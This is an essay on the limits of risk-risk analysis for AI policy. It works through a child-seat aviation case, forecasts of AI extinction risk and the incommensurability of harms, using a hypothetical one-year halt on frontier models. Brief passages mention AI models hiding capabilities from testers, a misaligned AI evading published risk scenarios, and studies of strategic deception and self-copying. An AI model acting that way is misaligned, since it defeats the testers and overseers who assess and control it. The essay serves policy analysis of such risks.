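# The limits of risk-risk analysis for AI: deep uncertainty, irreversibility and strategic adversaries

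## What risk-risk analysis compares and what it takes for granted

Risk-risk analysis, or risk tradeoff analysis, is a method for judging a protective measure by comparing the risk it reduces with the other risks it raises or lowers. The economist Lester Lave developed the idea in 1981, and Graham and Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) gave it most of its present vocabulary through nine American case studies. By 2002, federal judges had sent rules back to agencies for ignoring side effects, Congress had considered several bills to make such analysis compulsory, and Graham had become head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations (Rascoff and Revesz, *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, 2002).

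Arguments about artificial intelligence now often weigh one risk against another. A rule that slows the most capable AI systems might lower the chance of a disaster, but it might also delay new medicines or leave a less careful rival in the lead. Risk-risk analysis was developed for problems like pesticides, drinking water and car safety, where harms recur and analysts can count them. Many of the feared harms of advanced AI have never happened. Some would be permanent, and their likelihood depends on how companies, governments and perhaps the AI systems themselves respond to a policy. Whether risk-risk analysis can still give usable answers about AI depends on what the method requires, which is easiest to see in a case where it works well.

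### Terms and types

The *target risk* is the danger a measure is meant to reduce. A *countervailing risk* is a danger the measure creates or increases. Passenger-side airbags in cars involve both. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites US government figures showing that by 1997 these airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. An *ancillary benefit* is a reduction in some other risk that the measure wasn't meant to reduce. For example, regulators introduced stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust to clean the air, but the limits also reduced deaths from exhaust poisoning in accidents and suicides.

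A *risk-superior option* lowers both the target risk and the countervailing risk. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults, whereas a "smart" airbag that killed fewer children and saved more adults would be risk-superior. Wiener regards searching for such options as the real purpose of studying side effects.

Until one turns up, somebody has to choose. Wiener's rule is to pick the option with the largest difference between the reduction in target risk (ΔTR) and the increase in countervailing risk (ΔCR):

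max (ΔTR − ΔCR)

Suppose one measure prevents 100 deaths and causes 30, while a milder one prevents 60 and causes 5. The first saves a net 70 lives and the second 55, so the rule of choosing the largest net gain favors the first. "Do no harm" would forbid both measures, while "do more good than harm" would allow both without giving the regulator a way to choose between them.

Graham and Wiener sort tradeoffs by whether the kind of harm and the people harmed stay the same. Their two-by-two table, here with examples that Wiener discusses, looks like this:

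| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | *Risk offset*: surgery on the carotid artery prevents strokes and causes some | *Risk substitution*: chlorine in drinking water kills microbes and may cause cancer |
| **Different people** | *Risk transfer*: airbags save adults and kill some children | *Risk transformation*: an asbestos ban prevents cancers, and worse brake linings may kill motorists |

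The comparison gets harder toward the lower right, where the harms differ in kind and fairness is also at issue. Graham and Wiener therefore weigh the probability of each harm, its severity, the number of people exposed, how certain the evidence is, when the harm would occur, and who would bear it. These factors can change the answer considerably. In one survey that Wiener reports, people facing equal probabilities of death preferred a fatal injury to a fatal cancer by a factor of about two.

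Analysts disagree about whether to count lost income as a countervailing risk. Some do, because regulation costs money and poorer people tend to die younger. Wiener objects that this confuses a treatment's side effects with its price, since even a free medicine can poison the patient. Rascoff and Revesz see no sharp line between the two and group them together. The choice matters for any measure that slows a whole industry, because the income effect could then exceed every other effect in the comparison.

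### A worked case: child seats on aircraft

In the United States a child under two may fly on an adult's lap. A safety seat protects the child better in a crash, but a rule requiring one would make most families buy another ticket. Some families would drive instead, and driving is more dangerous. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Congress that such a rule would save at most five infants in ten years and cause a net increase of 82 deaths. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, thought the agency had overestimated how many families would drive. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommended the rule in 2001 and wrote that no data supported the worry about driving.

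*Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) first estimates how many deaths the rule would prevent. Children under two account for about 6.5 million boardings a year. At the average rate for 1982 to 2001, 27.7 deaths per 100 million boardings, 1.8 of them would die each year if they ran the same risk as everyone else. A safety seat can help only in crashes that someone survives, which account for 30 percent of airline deaths, and that leaves 0.54 deaths a year. Newman and colleagues assume that in such a crash an infant in a safety seat runs half the average passenger's risk and an infant on a lap runs 1.25 times the average. The difference is 0.75, so the rule would prevent 0.54 × 0.75, or about 0.4 deaths a year. Less and more favorable assumptions give estimates from 0.05 to 1.6.

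On the other side are the roads. The study assumes 300 extra miles of driving for each boarding that a family gives up. If every family with an infant drove, that would come to 1.95 billion miles a year. The national average was 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles. A family car carries more people than most, which raises the figure by half, but its driver is probably sober, about thirty and often on a good highway, which cuts it to roughly three tenths. The result is 0.66 deaths per 100 million miles, or 12.9 a year. The same families would no longer be exposed to plane crashes, and for parties of three that saves about 5.4 lives a year. If all of them drove, then, the net loss would be about 7.5 lives. The share of families at which the rule stops saving lives is

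0.4 ÷ (12.9 − 5.4) ≈ 5.4 percent.

The threshold rises to about 13 percent if the average diverted trip is 200 miles per boarding and falls to about 1 percent if these parents drive no more safely than the average American. Newman and colleagues settled on a range of 5 to 10 percent and thought anything above 15 percent unlikely.

They did not estimate how many families would actually drive. The FAA did so in its *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011). It assumed that a third of families would switch from flying to driving on trips under 500 miles, falling to 5 percent on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles, for an overall rate of 14 percent. It estimated that this would cause 72 additional deaths over ten years, while at most one infant would be saved. In 32 years of accident records, the agency found three infants whom a safety seat would have saved, the most recent in 1994.

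The FAA's figure of 72 deaths is much less certain than it looks. With a 14 percent share, the 2003 model gives a net loss of about seven lives in ten years, a tenth as many. The FAA assumed more than twice the diverted mileage and nearly twice the deaths per mile, and it subtracted nothing for deaths avoided in the air. There was little to subtract by then, because the airline fatality rate had fallen from 25 per 100 million occupants in 1987–1994 to 0.3 in the latest four years. Safer flights also mean that safety seats can save fewer lives. If they save one infant per decade instead of four, the break-even share drops to roughly 1 percent. The conclusion that the rule would cause a net loss of life is therefore much firmer than any estimate of the loss's size, and that conclusion was enough to decide about the rule.

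The case is partly a risk offset, because some infants would die on the road instead of in the air, and partly a risk transfer to parents, siblings and other road users. It also has a risk-superior option, which is to let parents reserve an adjacent seat for free whenever the flight has room. The FAA's 1995 analysis found this far better, since a family that pays nothing extra has no reason to drive. Fuller planes have since made that option less useful.

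### Five conditions behind the answer

The calculation worked because analysts could estimate probabilities from repeated events, the harms shared a unit, the regulator could correct a mistake, nobody was trying to defeat the rule, and the possible outcomes were known. These conditions make the analysis easier, but Wiener does not treat them as necessary. Wiener requires only a comparison of likelihood and importance, and a reasonable search for side effects.

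*Probabilities from repeated events.* Millions of flights and billions of road miles a year produce stable accident rates. Only the share of families who would drive instead of fly had no such record, so Newman and colleagues calculated a threshold of 5 to 10 percent. A regulator then needed to know only whether the true share was above or below it. This technique is useful when a single number is missing and there is some evidence about its range, but it helps much less when every term in the equation is a guess. For Wiener, the best choice depends on the probabilities of the outcomes, but the comparison need not be formal or quantitative. Risk-risk analysis can therefore proceed without observed frequencies, but it still requires some judgment of how likely each harm is.

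*A common unit of harm.* The seat calculation compares deaths with deaths, mostly among the same families. Injuries would have needed their own weight, but the FAA expected about 1,400 additional serious injuries on the roads in ten years, which favored the same option as the deaths did, so nobody had to decide how many injuries equal a death. Wiener accepts that risks differ in kind and that weighing them is not simple arithmetic, but he rejects the conclusion that one should therefore decline to weigh them: "Not to compare is to compare arbitrarily." On this view, people can decide without a single scale, but any decision implicitly ranks the options.

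Risk-risk analysis takes for granted that mistakes can be corrected. If the FAA had required safety seats and road deaths had risen, it could have withdrawn the rule. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (Lofstedt and Schlag, 2016) describes a similar reversal in England. Regulators ordered surgeons to remove tonsils with disposable instruments because they feared that reusable ones might spread the human form of mad cow disease. Several hundred patients suffered excess bleeding and one died. The regulators reversed the order in less than a year, which could not undo the death but stopped further harm.

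Wiener's formula has no term for reversibility, so the method does not require it for a single comparison, but its developers' optimism about the long run depends on it. Wiener's main example is surgery. In the 1860s Joseph Lister introduced antiseptics because so many amputation patients were dying of infected wounds, and in one hospital the death rate fell from 45 to 15 percent. Medicine found this risk-superior option after many failures, which the profession survived and could learn from.

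Risk-risk analysis takes for granted that no opponent will keep adapting to the measure. The whole countervailing risk in the parents' case comes from their response to the rule, but they are responding to the price of a ticket, in a way that economists can estimate from earlier price changes, and they have no interest in making the rule fail. The analysis can also include less innocent reactions. Wiener's list of countervailing risks includes violence among drug dealers after prohibition and crashes when police chase suspects, which enter the formula as part of ΔCR, like any other side effect. That is adequate as long as ΔCR stays the same once the measure is in force, which is harder to assume for smugglers than for parents.

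Risk-risk analysis takes for granted that the possible outcomes are known. Nobody involved in the seat dispute expected a kind of harm that was missing from the tables. Wiener recognizes that tracing every consequence would take forever, and recommends minimizing the combined cost of further analysis and of the errors that remain without it. An analyst may therefore stop with an incomplete list. But deciding when to stop requires a rough idea of how bad the missing outcomes could be, and the analyst may not have one for a technology without precedent.

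### Disputes on home ground

Even when all five conditions hold, an analyst can bias the result by leaving out an effect. The 5.4 air deaths that families avoid by driving are an ancillary benefit of the seat rule. Omitting them lowers the break-even share from 5.4 to 3.1 percent and makes the rule look worse than it is.

Rascoff and Revesz argued that analysts routinely made this kind of omission. Studies of risk tradeoffs looked for the new harms that a regulation caused and ignored its unplanned benefits, so the results were consistently biased against regulation. Unplanned benefits are easy to find. Measures against greenhouse gases also reduce ordinary air pollution, and aspirin, which doctors first gave for pain and fever, turned out to prevent heart attacks. Rascoff and Revesz thought that review by the White House and the courts made the bias worse, because it gave opponents of a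 rule more opportunities than its supporters. In one case, industry groups argued that ground-level ozone, a component of smog, shields people from ultraviolet light, so cleaner air would cause more skin cancer and cataracts. An appeals court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to investigate, and the agency judged the effect negligible compared with the health benefits of reducing ozone.

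The charge fits Wiener's 1998 formula, which subtracts countervailing risks but adds nothing for ancillary benefits. It also fits the early case studies, as Lofstedt and Schlag concede. They defend the imbalance by arguing that officials like to regulate and will play down the risks of their own rules, so outside researchers can fairly focus on those risks. That may be a sensible division of labor among researchers, but it cannot justify a verdict on a measure, which requires adding up both sides. Little disagreement remains that both sides should count. Wiener's later work calls for counting ancillary harms and benefits alike, and *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM*, an essay by Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, defines the method as a comparison of how policies change risks in either direction. With ancillary benefits included, the 1998 formula becomes ΔTR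 plus ancillary benefits, minus ΔCR.

A second group of critics doubted that the tradeoffs were real. In *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008) reviewed many published examples and concluded that only a few were real tradeoffs. In many cases a safer alternative had been available when the regulator acted. In others the countervailing risk did not exist or never materialized. They also concluded that fear of tradeoffs was not a good reason to reject the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive.

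Graham and Wiener (2008) replied in a comment on *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* that the critics had used faulty criteria to select and classify the cases, and that the critics' data still showed many tradeoffs worth regulators' attention. The sharpest exchange was about asbestos in brake linings. The critics saw too little evidence that a ban would cause more road deaths. According to Lofstedt and Schlag, Graham and Wiener answered that the critics had passed over the longer discussion in the 1995 book and a federal court's extended treatment of the question in 1991. The debate continued in Hansen and Tickner's *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective* (2008) and Graham and Wiener's rejoinder, *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs* (2008).

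The critics' argument from safer alternatives is weaker than their complaint about evidence. Infection killed surgical patients before Lister whether or not antiseptics were possible, and a regulator who bans a product without asking what will replace it can do harm even if a good replacement is available. The complaint about evidence is more serious because a court's discussion of a predicted effect is not a count of deaths. Wiener had conceded ten years earlier that some claimed tradeoffs were surely exaggerated. Wiener's example was people who count injuries to workers at toxic waste sites but forget that the same workers would also face risks in other jobs, so that only the difference belongs in the comparison. A countervailing risk thus needs the same quality of evidence as a target risk, including a realistic account of what would have happened without the measure. This requirement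 is easy to forget when the countervailing risk is a plausible prediction about the future.

### The running example: a one-year halt

Suppose a government, alone or with others, stops the development of more capable frontier models for one year. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Models already in use stay in use.

The halt has two target risks. A new model might pursue aims its developers did not intend, with catastrophic results they could not stop. Or people might use a new model to do great damage, for example by designing a biological weapon or attacking the systems that run a power grid.

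The countervailing risks are more varied:

- Developers in countries outside the halt might take the lead and build the same dangerous systems with less care.
- Developers inside it might continue in secret, where neither regulators nor outside researchers can see what they are doing.
- Chips and research ideas might pile up during the year, so that capabilities jump when the halt ends.
- Safety research that needs newer models might stall.
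- Medicines and other useful discoveries might arrive later, a harm that resembles "drug lag", the cost in health of slow drug approval.
- Slower growth might leave people with less income and so, on the broader definition, in worse health.
- The powers that a government acquires to enforce the halt might outlast it and serve other purposes.

Ancillary benefits would include another year for schools, employers and legislatures to adapt to existing models, and data centers might need less new electricity. A reliable test for dangerous behavior in a new model, if someone invented one, could be a risk-superior option, because developers could hold back the dangerous models and release the rest without delay.

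These risks belong to different categories in Graham and Wiener's table. A catastrophe caused by a foreign rival instead of a domestic company is a risk offset, because the harm is the same and, if the catastrophe is global, the victims are too. The death of a patient waiting for a medicine is a risk transformation, because the harm is of a different kind and falls on people who are ill now.

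## Deep uncertainty: when the probabilities cannot be agreed

Sorting the halt's risks into categories does not show how likely they are, and there is no record of past accidents from which to estimate the probability that AI systems will kill everyone. How useful a comparison of the risks can still be depends on what the analyst doesn't know.

### From known odds to unlisted outcomes

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), reserved the word "risk" for situations in which people know the odds, either from the structure of a game or from counting past cases. The chance of dying on a flight, estimated from deaths per million flights, is a risk in this narrow sense. ("Target risk" and "countervailing risk" use the word more loosely, for any danger.) Knight used "uncertainty" for situations in which people can say what might happen but have no sound basis for estimating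 the odds. In 1937, John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as examples of uncertainty, and contrasted them with roulette.

Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat known and unknown odds differently. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense if they think black has less than a one-in-three chance. The second makes sense only if they think yellow has less than a one-in-three chance, which means that black has more. No single probability for black fits both choices. People seem to avoid bets whose odds they don't know.

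Ellsberg's gamblers know which colors are in the urn. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts of frontier AI don't even know the possible outcomes, a condition the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call "radical uncertainty". The paper contrasts this with drug safety. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like, what it costs and how to test for it. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make such harms countable. Probability theory assumes this work has been done, because it assigns numbers to events that somebody can describe and tell apart. If some events are missing from the list, nobody knows how much probability to set aside for them.

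The harder cases are usually called *deep uncertainty*. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), defines it as a state in which analysts don't know, or decision-makers can't agree on, the right model of what drives the future, the probabilities to put into that model, or the value of the possible outcomes. Under this definition, a government is deeply uncertain if one adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, another puts it at 0.01 percent, and neither can show that the other is wrong, even if both feel sure. *Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, likewise treats experts' failure to agree on probabilities as a problem that probabilities cannot solve.

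More data wouldn't easily resolve disagreement about the probabilities of AI risks. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that developers can predict fairly well how much a model's overall error will fall as they add data and computing power, but not which abilities it will gain. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2 percent of them, but OpenAI's o3 then solved more than 25 percent. Kolt and colleagues add that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every system that relies on it, so a record of small, separate failures may be a poor guide to large ones.

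### The break-even point for a one-year halt

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Suppose that the models delayed by a one-year halt would have prevented every one of those deaths, so that the halt costs 62 million lives. Suppose also that its only benefit is a lower chance that AI kills everyone now alive, about 8.3 billion people. The halt breaks even if it lowers that chance by

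62 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points.

If AI would have saved only a tenth of those lives, the halt results in 6.2 million deaths and the threshold falls to 0.075 percentage points. Both calculations leave out the halt's other countervailing risks and weight all deaths equally, regardless of age. Nick Bostrom's timing model instead counts years of life, and the danger in it falls as safety research continues. Both calculations also leave out people not yet born, and counting them could push the threshold close to zero.

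The child-seat threshold was useful because most analysts could agree which side of it the missing number was on. Here they can't. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The results appear in an essay by two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Dividing the two thresholds by each estimate gives the share of the total risk that the halt would have to remove:

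| Estimate from the tournament | Chance of extinction | Share to remove if AI would save everyone | Share to remove if AI would save a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | 6% | 0.6% |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 1% | 75% | 7.5% |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | more than all of it | 20% |
| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | more than all of it | 30% |

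Under the superforecasters' median estimate, even a halt that made AI perfectly safe would cause more deaths than it prevented, but under the experts' median, a halt that removed a third of the danger would prevent many more than it caused. The result also reverses within the expert group, a quarter of whom gave estimates of 0.25 percent or less.

If AI would save only a tenth of the lives, the halt could break even on every row. That assumption looks more realistic than the first. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from the summer of 2026, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. The difference, 1.15 million deaths in that year, is less than 2 percent of 62 million. Other diseases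 would add to it, and neither figure measures the effect of a single year's delay. But the same experts expect American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress, a large gain but far from an end to death.

The calculation also needs an estimate of how much a halt would change the risk, because the threshold applies to that change. The tournament's participants estimated only the total risk. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why it is hard to get from one to the other. An astronomer can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, and then estimate how much deflection would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. Two people who agree on a 3 percent risk can therefore still disagree about the halt. One may think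 that an extra year of research would remove a third of the danger, while the other thinks that the year would let a careless rival take the lead and increase the danger.

### How far apart the estimates are

The tournament's organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-term questions was associated with particular views about the long term (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). They recruited 169 people and rewarded them for good arguments as well as good forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's mind. The quartiles in the table understate the disagreement. With seven participants left out, a reader commenting on *Survey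 of AI safety leaders on x-risk* put the 5th percentile of the extinction estimates at about one in a million and the 95th at 37 percent.

Track records have not settled the matter either. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. A government choosing between the two groups by their accuracy so far would have no reason to prefer one.

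In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12 percent. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, much of this gap came from broader differences in worldview, not just views about AI. If so, more arguments about AI alone may not resolve the disagreement.

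The newest large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. In May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. With slow progress, the median expert gave 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1 percent and 10 percent. In 2022 the experts' median for a catastrophe of that size by 2100 was 12 percent and the superforecasters' about 2 percent. The comparison is loose because the panels differ and the 2022 question didn't specify a pace of progress. But the difference between slow and rapid progress is now about as large as the difference between experts and superforecasters was then, and nobody knows which pace to expect. The written answers suggest another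 source of disagreement, as some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action before a very large one could happen.

The reduction in risk needed to justify a halt also depends on whether the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity or all of it. If it killed exactly a tenth, the halt would have to lower its probability by 7.5 percentage points to make up for 62 million lives. That is three quarters of the experts' estimate of the risk under rapid progress and more than their entire estimate under slow progress. People often don't say which definition of catastrophe they are using. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who give a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization.

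Experts and superforecasters are much closer on smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the public gave 35 percent. Superforecasters who doubt that AI will cause extinction therefore still think it is likely to do serious harm. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that another panel, of 272 experts, judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. These estimates can't be compared with the extinction figures because the threshold counts large financial losses as well as mass deaths.

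Even one group's answer may depend on how the question is worded. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports that in one of the institute's earlier surveys, a change of wording altered respondents' estimate of an existential risk by a factor of 750,000. An effect that large suggests that many respondents had no settled probability to report.

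### Adding to the list of catastrophes

Surveys can cover only catastrophes that somebody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that "God alone knows". Data on past harm covers only the first group, and people tend to assume that nothing worse than the worst known case can happen. Tests of new models cover some of the second group, but testers look for the dangers they have in mind, and a model may hide what it can do. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that nobody can anticipate every route to disaster, but they propose a way to shrink the third group.

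Their model is an exercise that the US government uses for terrorism insurance. In 2024 its questionnaire described an invented attack in detail, with a car bomb full of radioactive cesium on a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 in the morning, in a light southwesterly wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses. Carpenter and colleagues would do this for AI repeatedly, in a process they call "dark speculation":

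1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe, including who does what and in what order.
2. Insurance underwriters who did not write the story estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates for kinds of disaster that have really occurred.
4. The agency adds up the estimates, publishes them with the story and writes another one.

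The detail helps identify points at which somebody could intervene. In the example of a terrorist who gets a nerve agent recipe from an AI model, these include when the terrorist asks for the recipe and when the terrorist needs a laboratory.

As in ordinary insurance, an event that happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time has an expected loss of λξ a year. An analyst who doesn't speculate still has a probability π of noticing a risk that has to be imagined, and so will miss (1 − π)λξ of the expected annual loss on average. Suppose underwriters expect a certain attack on the power grid once in 50 years, at a cost of $200 billion. The expected loss is $4 billion a year, and an analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of the attack will underestimate that loss by $3 billion a year on average.

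This shows less than it seems to, because the formula measures the error against the underwriters' estimate and not against the truth. No cesium bomb has gone off in Atlanta, so there is no record against which to check their figures. Carpenter and colleagues accept that such errors make the total less precise, and they consider what happens if the underwriters are too anxious. One frightening story could then push the estimated risk past the point at which a regulator stops AI development. To guard against this, they keep the two jobs separate, so that underwriters are free to call a vivid story almost impossible. The model assumes that underwriters have some skill at this, but whether they would be good at it for events without precedent is an open question.

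Even after writing a hundred scenarios, no one can tell how many they have missed. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about the ones they haven't considered. They also note that a misaligned AI system might read the published scenarios and do something that isn't in them.

The method has another gap when used for risk-risk comparison, but this one is easier to fix. Carpenter and colleagues estimate the losses from AI but not its benefits. An agency assessing the one-year halt would also need stories about the halt, such as one in which a secret laboratory has an accident that no outsider can notice. Without them, the analysis would repeat the bias that Rascoff and Revesz criticized, this time in favor of regulation.

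### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only a few ways. One is to count similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to derive the number from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects them to large ones, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The remaining option is to rely on the forecaster's judgment, which a skeptic might accept from somebody with a good record.

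Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no track record could be long enough to show whether a forecaster overestimates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster who reports one-in-a-million risks as 1 percent would therefore go undetected. They suspect that many forecasters do overestimate AI risks, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. One popular scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens.

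Their objection is also political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and an expert's hunch doesn't qualify. They don't object to forecasts as research, or to forecasts of things like AI's economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

The usual reply is that a government's decision implies a probability even if the government doesn't state one. If it compares expected deaths and rejects the one-year halt, it is acting as if the halt would lower the risk by less than the threshold. Wiener made the same point about refusing to compare risks at all. Hickman's *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let others see who has been right about AI progress and can supplement scenarios and qualitative predictions. Narayanan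 and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which, as another reader of their essay noticed, is also a judgment of probability about an event without precedent.

They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a respectable political principle and can break a tie, but it doesn't show that continuing is safer than halting. Their fear that putting numbers on the risk leads straight to drastic measures also seems exaggerated. They write that even a 1 percent risk would imply enormous spending and perhaps a stop to AI development. But once the comparison includes the lives lost to delay, a 1 percent risk justifies the one-year halt only if the halt removes at least three quarters of that risk, or 7.5 percent of it on the more modest assumption about lives saved.

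The reply is too strong if it means that every choice reveals a probability. The people who bet on Ellsberg's urn make choices that no probability can explain. A government could likewise adopt or refuse the halt by following one of the decision rules that don't need agreed probabilities. Even a government that compares expected deaths reveals only whether its probability is above or below the threshold. That is much less precise than a forecast, but much easier to defend in public, because the government can ask critics which assumption they would change.

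Some researchers grade the evidence instead of estimating odds. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of traits that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They asked whether each study measured what it was meant to measure and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating they explicitly define as a description of the evidence and not a probability. The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, so the rating provides little information about the systems of late 2026. A regulator can use a grade of this kind to decide where to fund better tests, but cannot use it in a calculation with a figure such as 62 million deaths.

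Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who raised the problem of uncertainty asked whether such policies should also do good if the risk is high. The one-year halt fails the first test because, if the risk is negligible, it delays medicines without doing any good. Rejecting every restriction fails the second test if a restriction would have prevented the catastrophe.

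## Commensurability: whether unlike harms fit on one scale

Suppose the forecasters settled their disagreement and told the government exactly what a one-year halt would do. In this hypothetical case, 100,000 patients would die because the halt delayed medical advances, but the chance of permanent authoritarian rule, in which a small group uses AI to hold power, would fall by a tenth of a percentage point. The government would still have to decide whether a slightly smaller chance of losing self-government is worth 100,000 lives.

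### Three different claims

Someone who says that these harms "can't be compared" may mean any of the following:

- The harms are *incommensurable*. They share no unit, so nobody can say how many deaths equal the loss of self-government.
- The harms are *incomparable*. Neither is worse than the other, and they aren't equally bad either.
- One harm is worse, or they are equally bad, but nobody knows which.

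The philosopher Ruth Chang complains that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for a "jumble of loosely related ideas" (Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of somebody who is sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal but can't say how much better. In Chang's terms, the two breakfasts are incommensurable but comparable. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), instead used "incommensurable" only for things that nobody can rank at all. Chang's usage suits policy better, because regulators can often rank harms that have no common unit. For example, they can judge a million deaths to be worse than one person's rash without an exchange rate between the two.

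A government's next step depends on which claim is true. If it doesn't know which harm is worse, more research or thought may help. If the harms only lack a common unit, it can still rank them by judgment. If they are incomparable, neither option is better, so no study can find one that is.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have argued that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. Their argument applies to the government's two options, Halt and Continue, as follows.

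1. An official who knows all the facts judges that Halt is not better than Continue and that Continue is not better than Halt.
2. Continue-plus is the same as Continue, except that a hospital program saves 100 more people. It is clearly better than Continue.
3. If Halt and Continue were exactly equal, anything better than Continue would also be better than Halt. Continue-plus would therefore be better than Halt.
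4. The official thinks about Continue-plus and still doesn't find it better than Halt.
5. So Halt and Continue were not equal.

If two piles of money each hold $100, adding a dollar to either one makes it worth more than the other. If the official's two options were equal in the same way, a hundred extra lives would have settled the choice. The official still hesitates, so the options can't be equal.

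Raz would call the two options incommensurable, meaning that no ranking holds between them. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that they may still be comparable through a fourth relation, being "on a par". Careers in accounting and skydiving might be related in this way. Chang supports this with a "chaining argument", which can also be applied to the halt. The official finds a halt that causes 50 million deaths for the same tenth of a point plainly worse than Continue, so the two are comparable. The death toll is then lowered by a hundred at a time until it reaches 100,000. If so small a change can never make comparable options incomparable, the final halt is still comparable with Continue. That assumption is the weak point, because similar reasoning would imply that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are taken away, since removing one grain never seems to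 make the difference.

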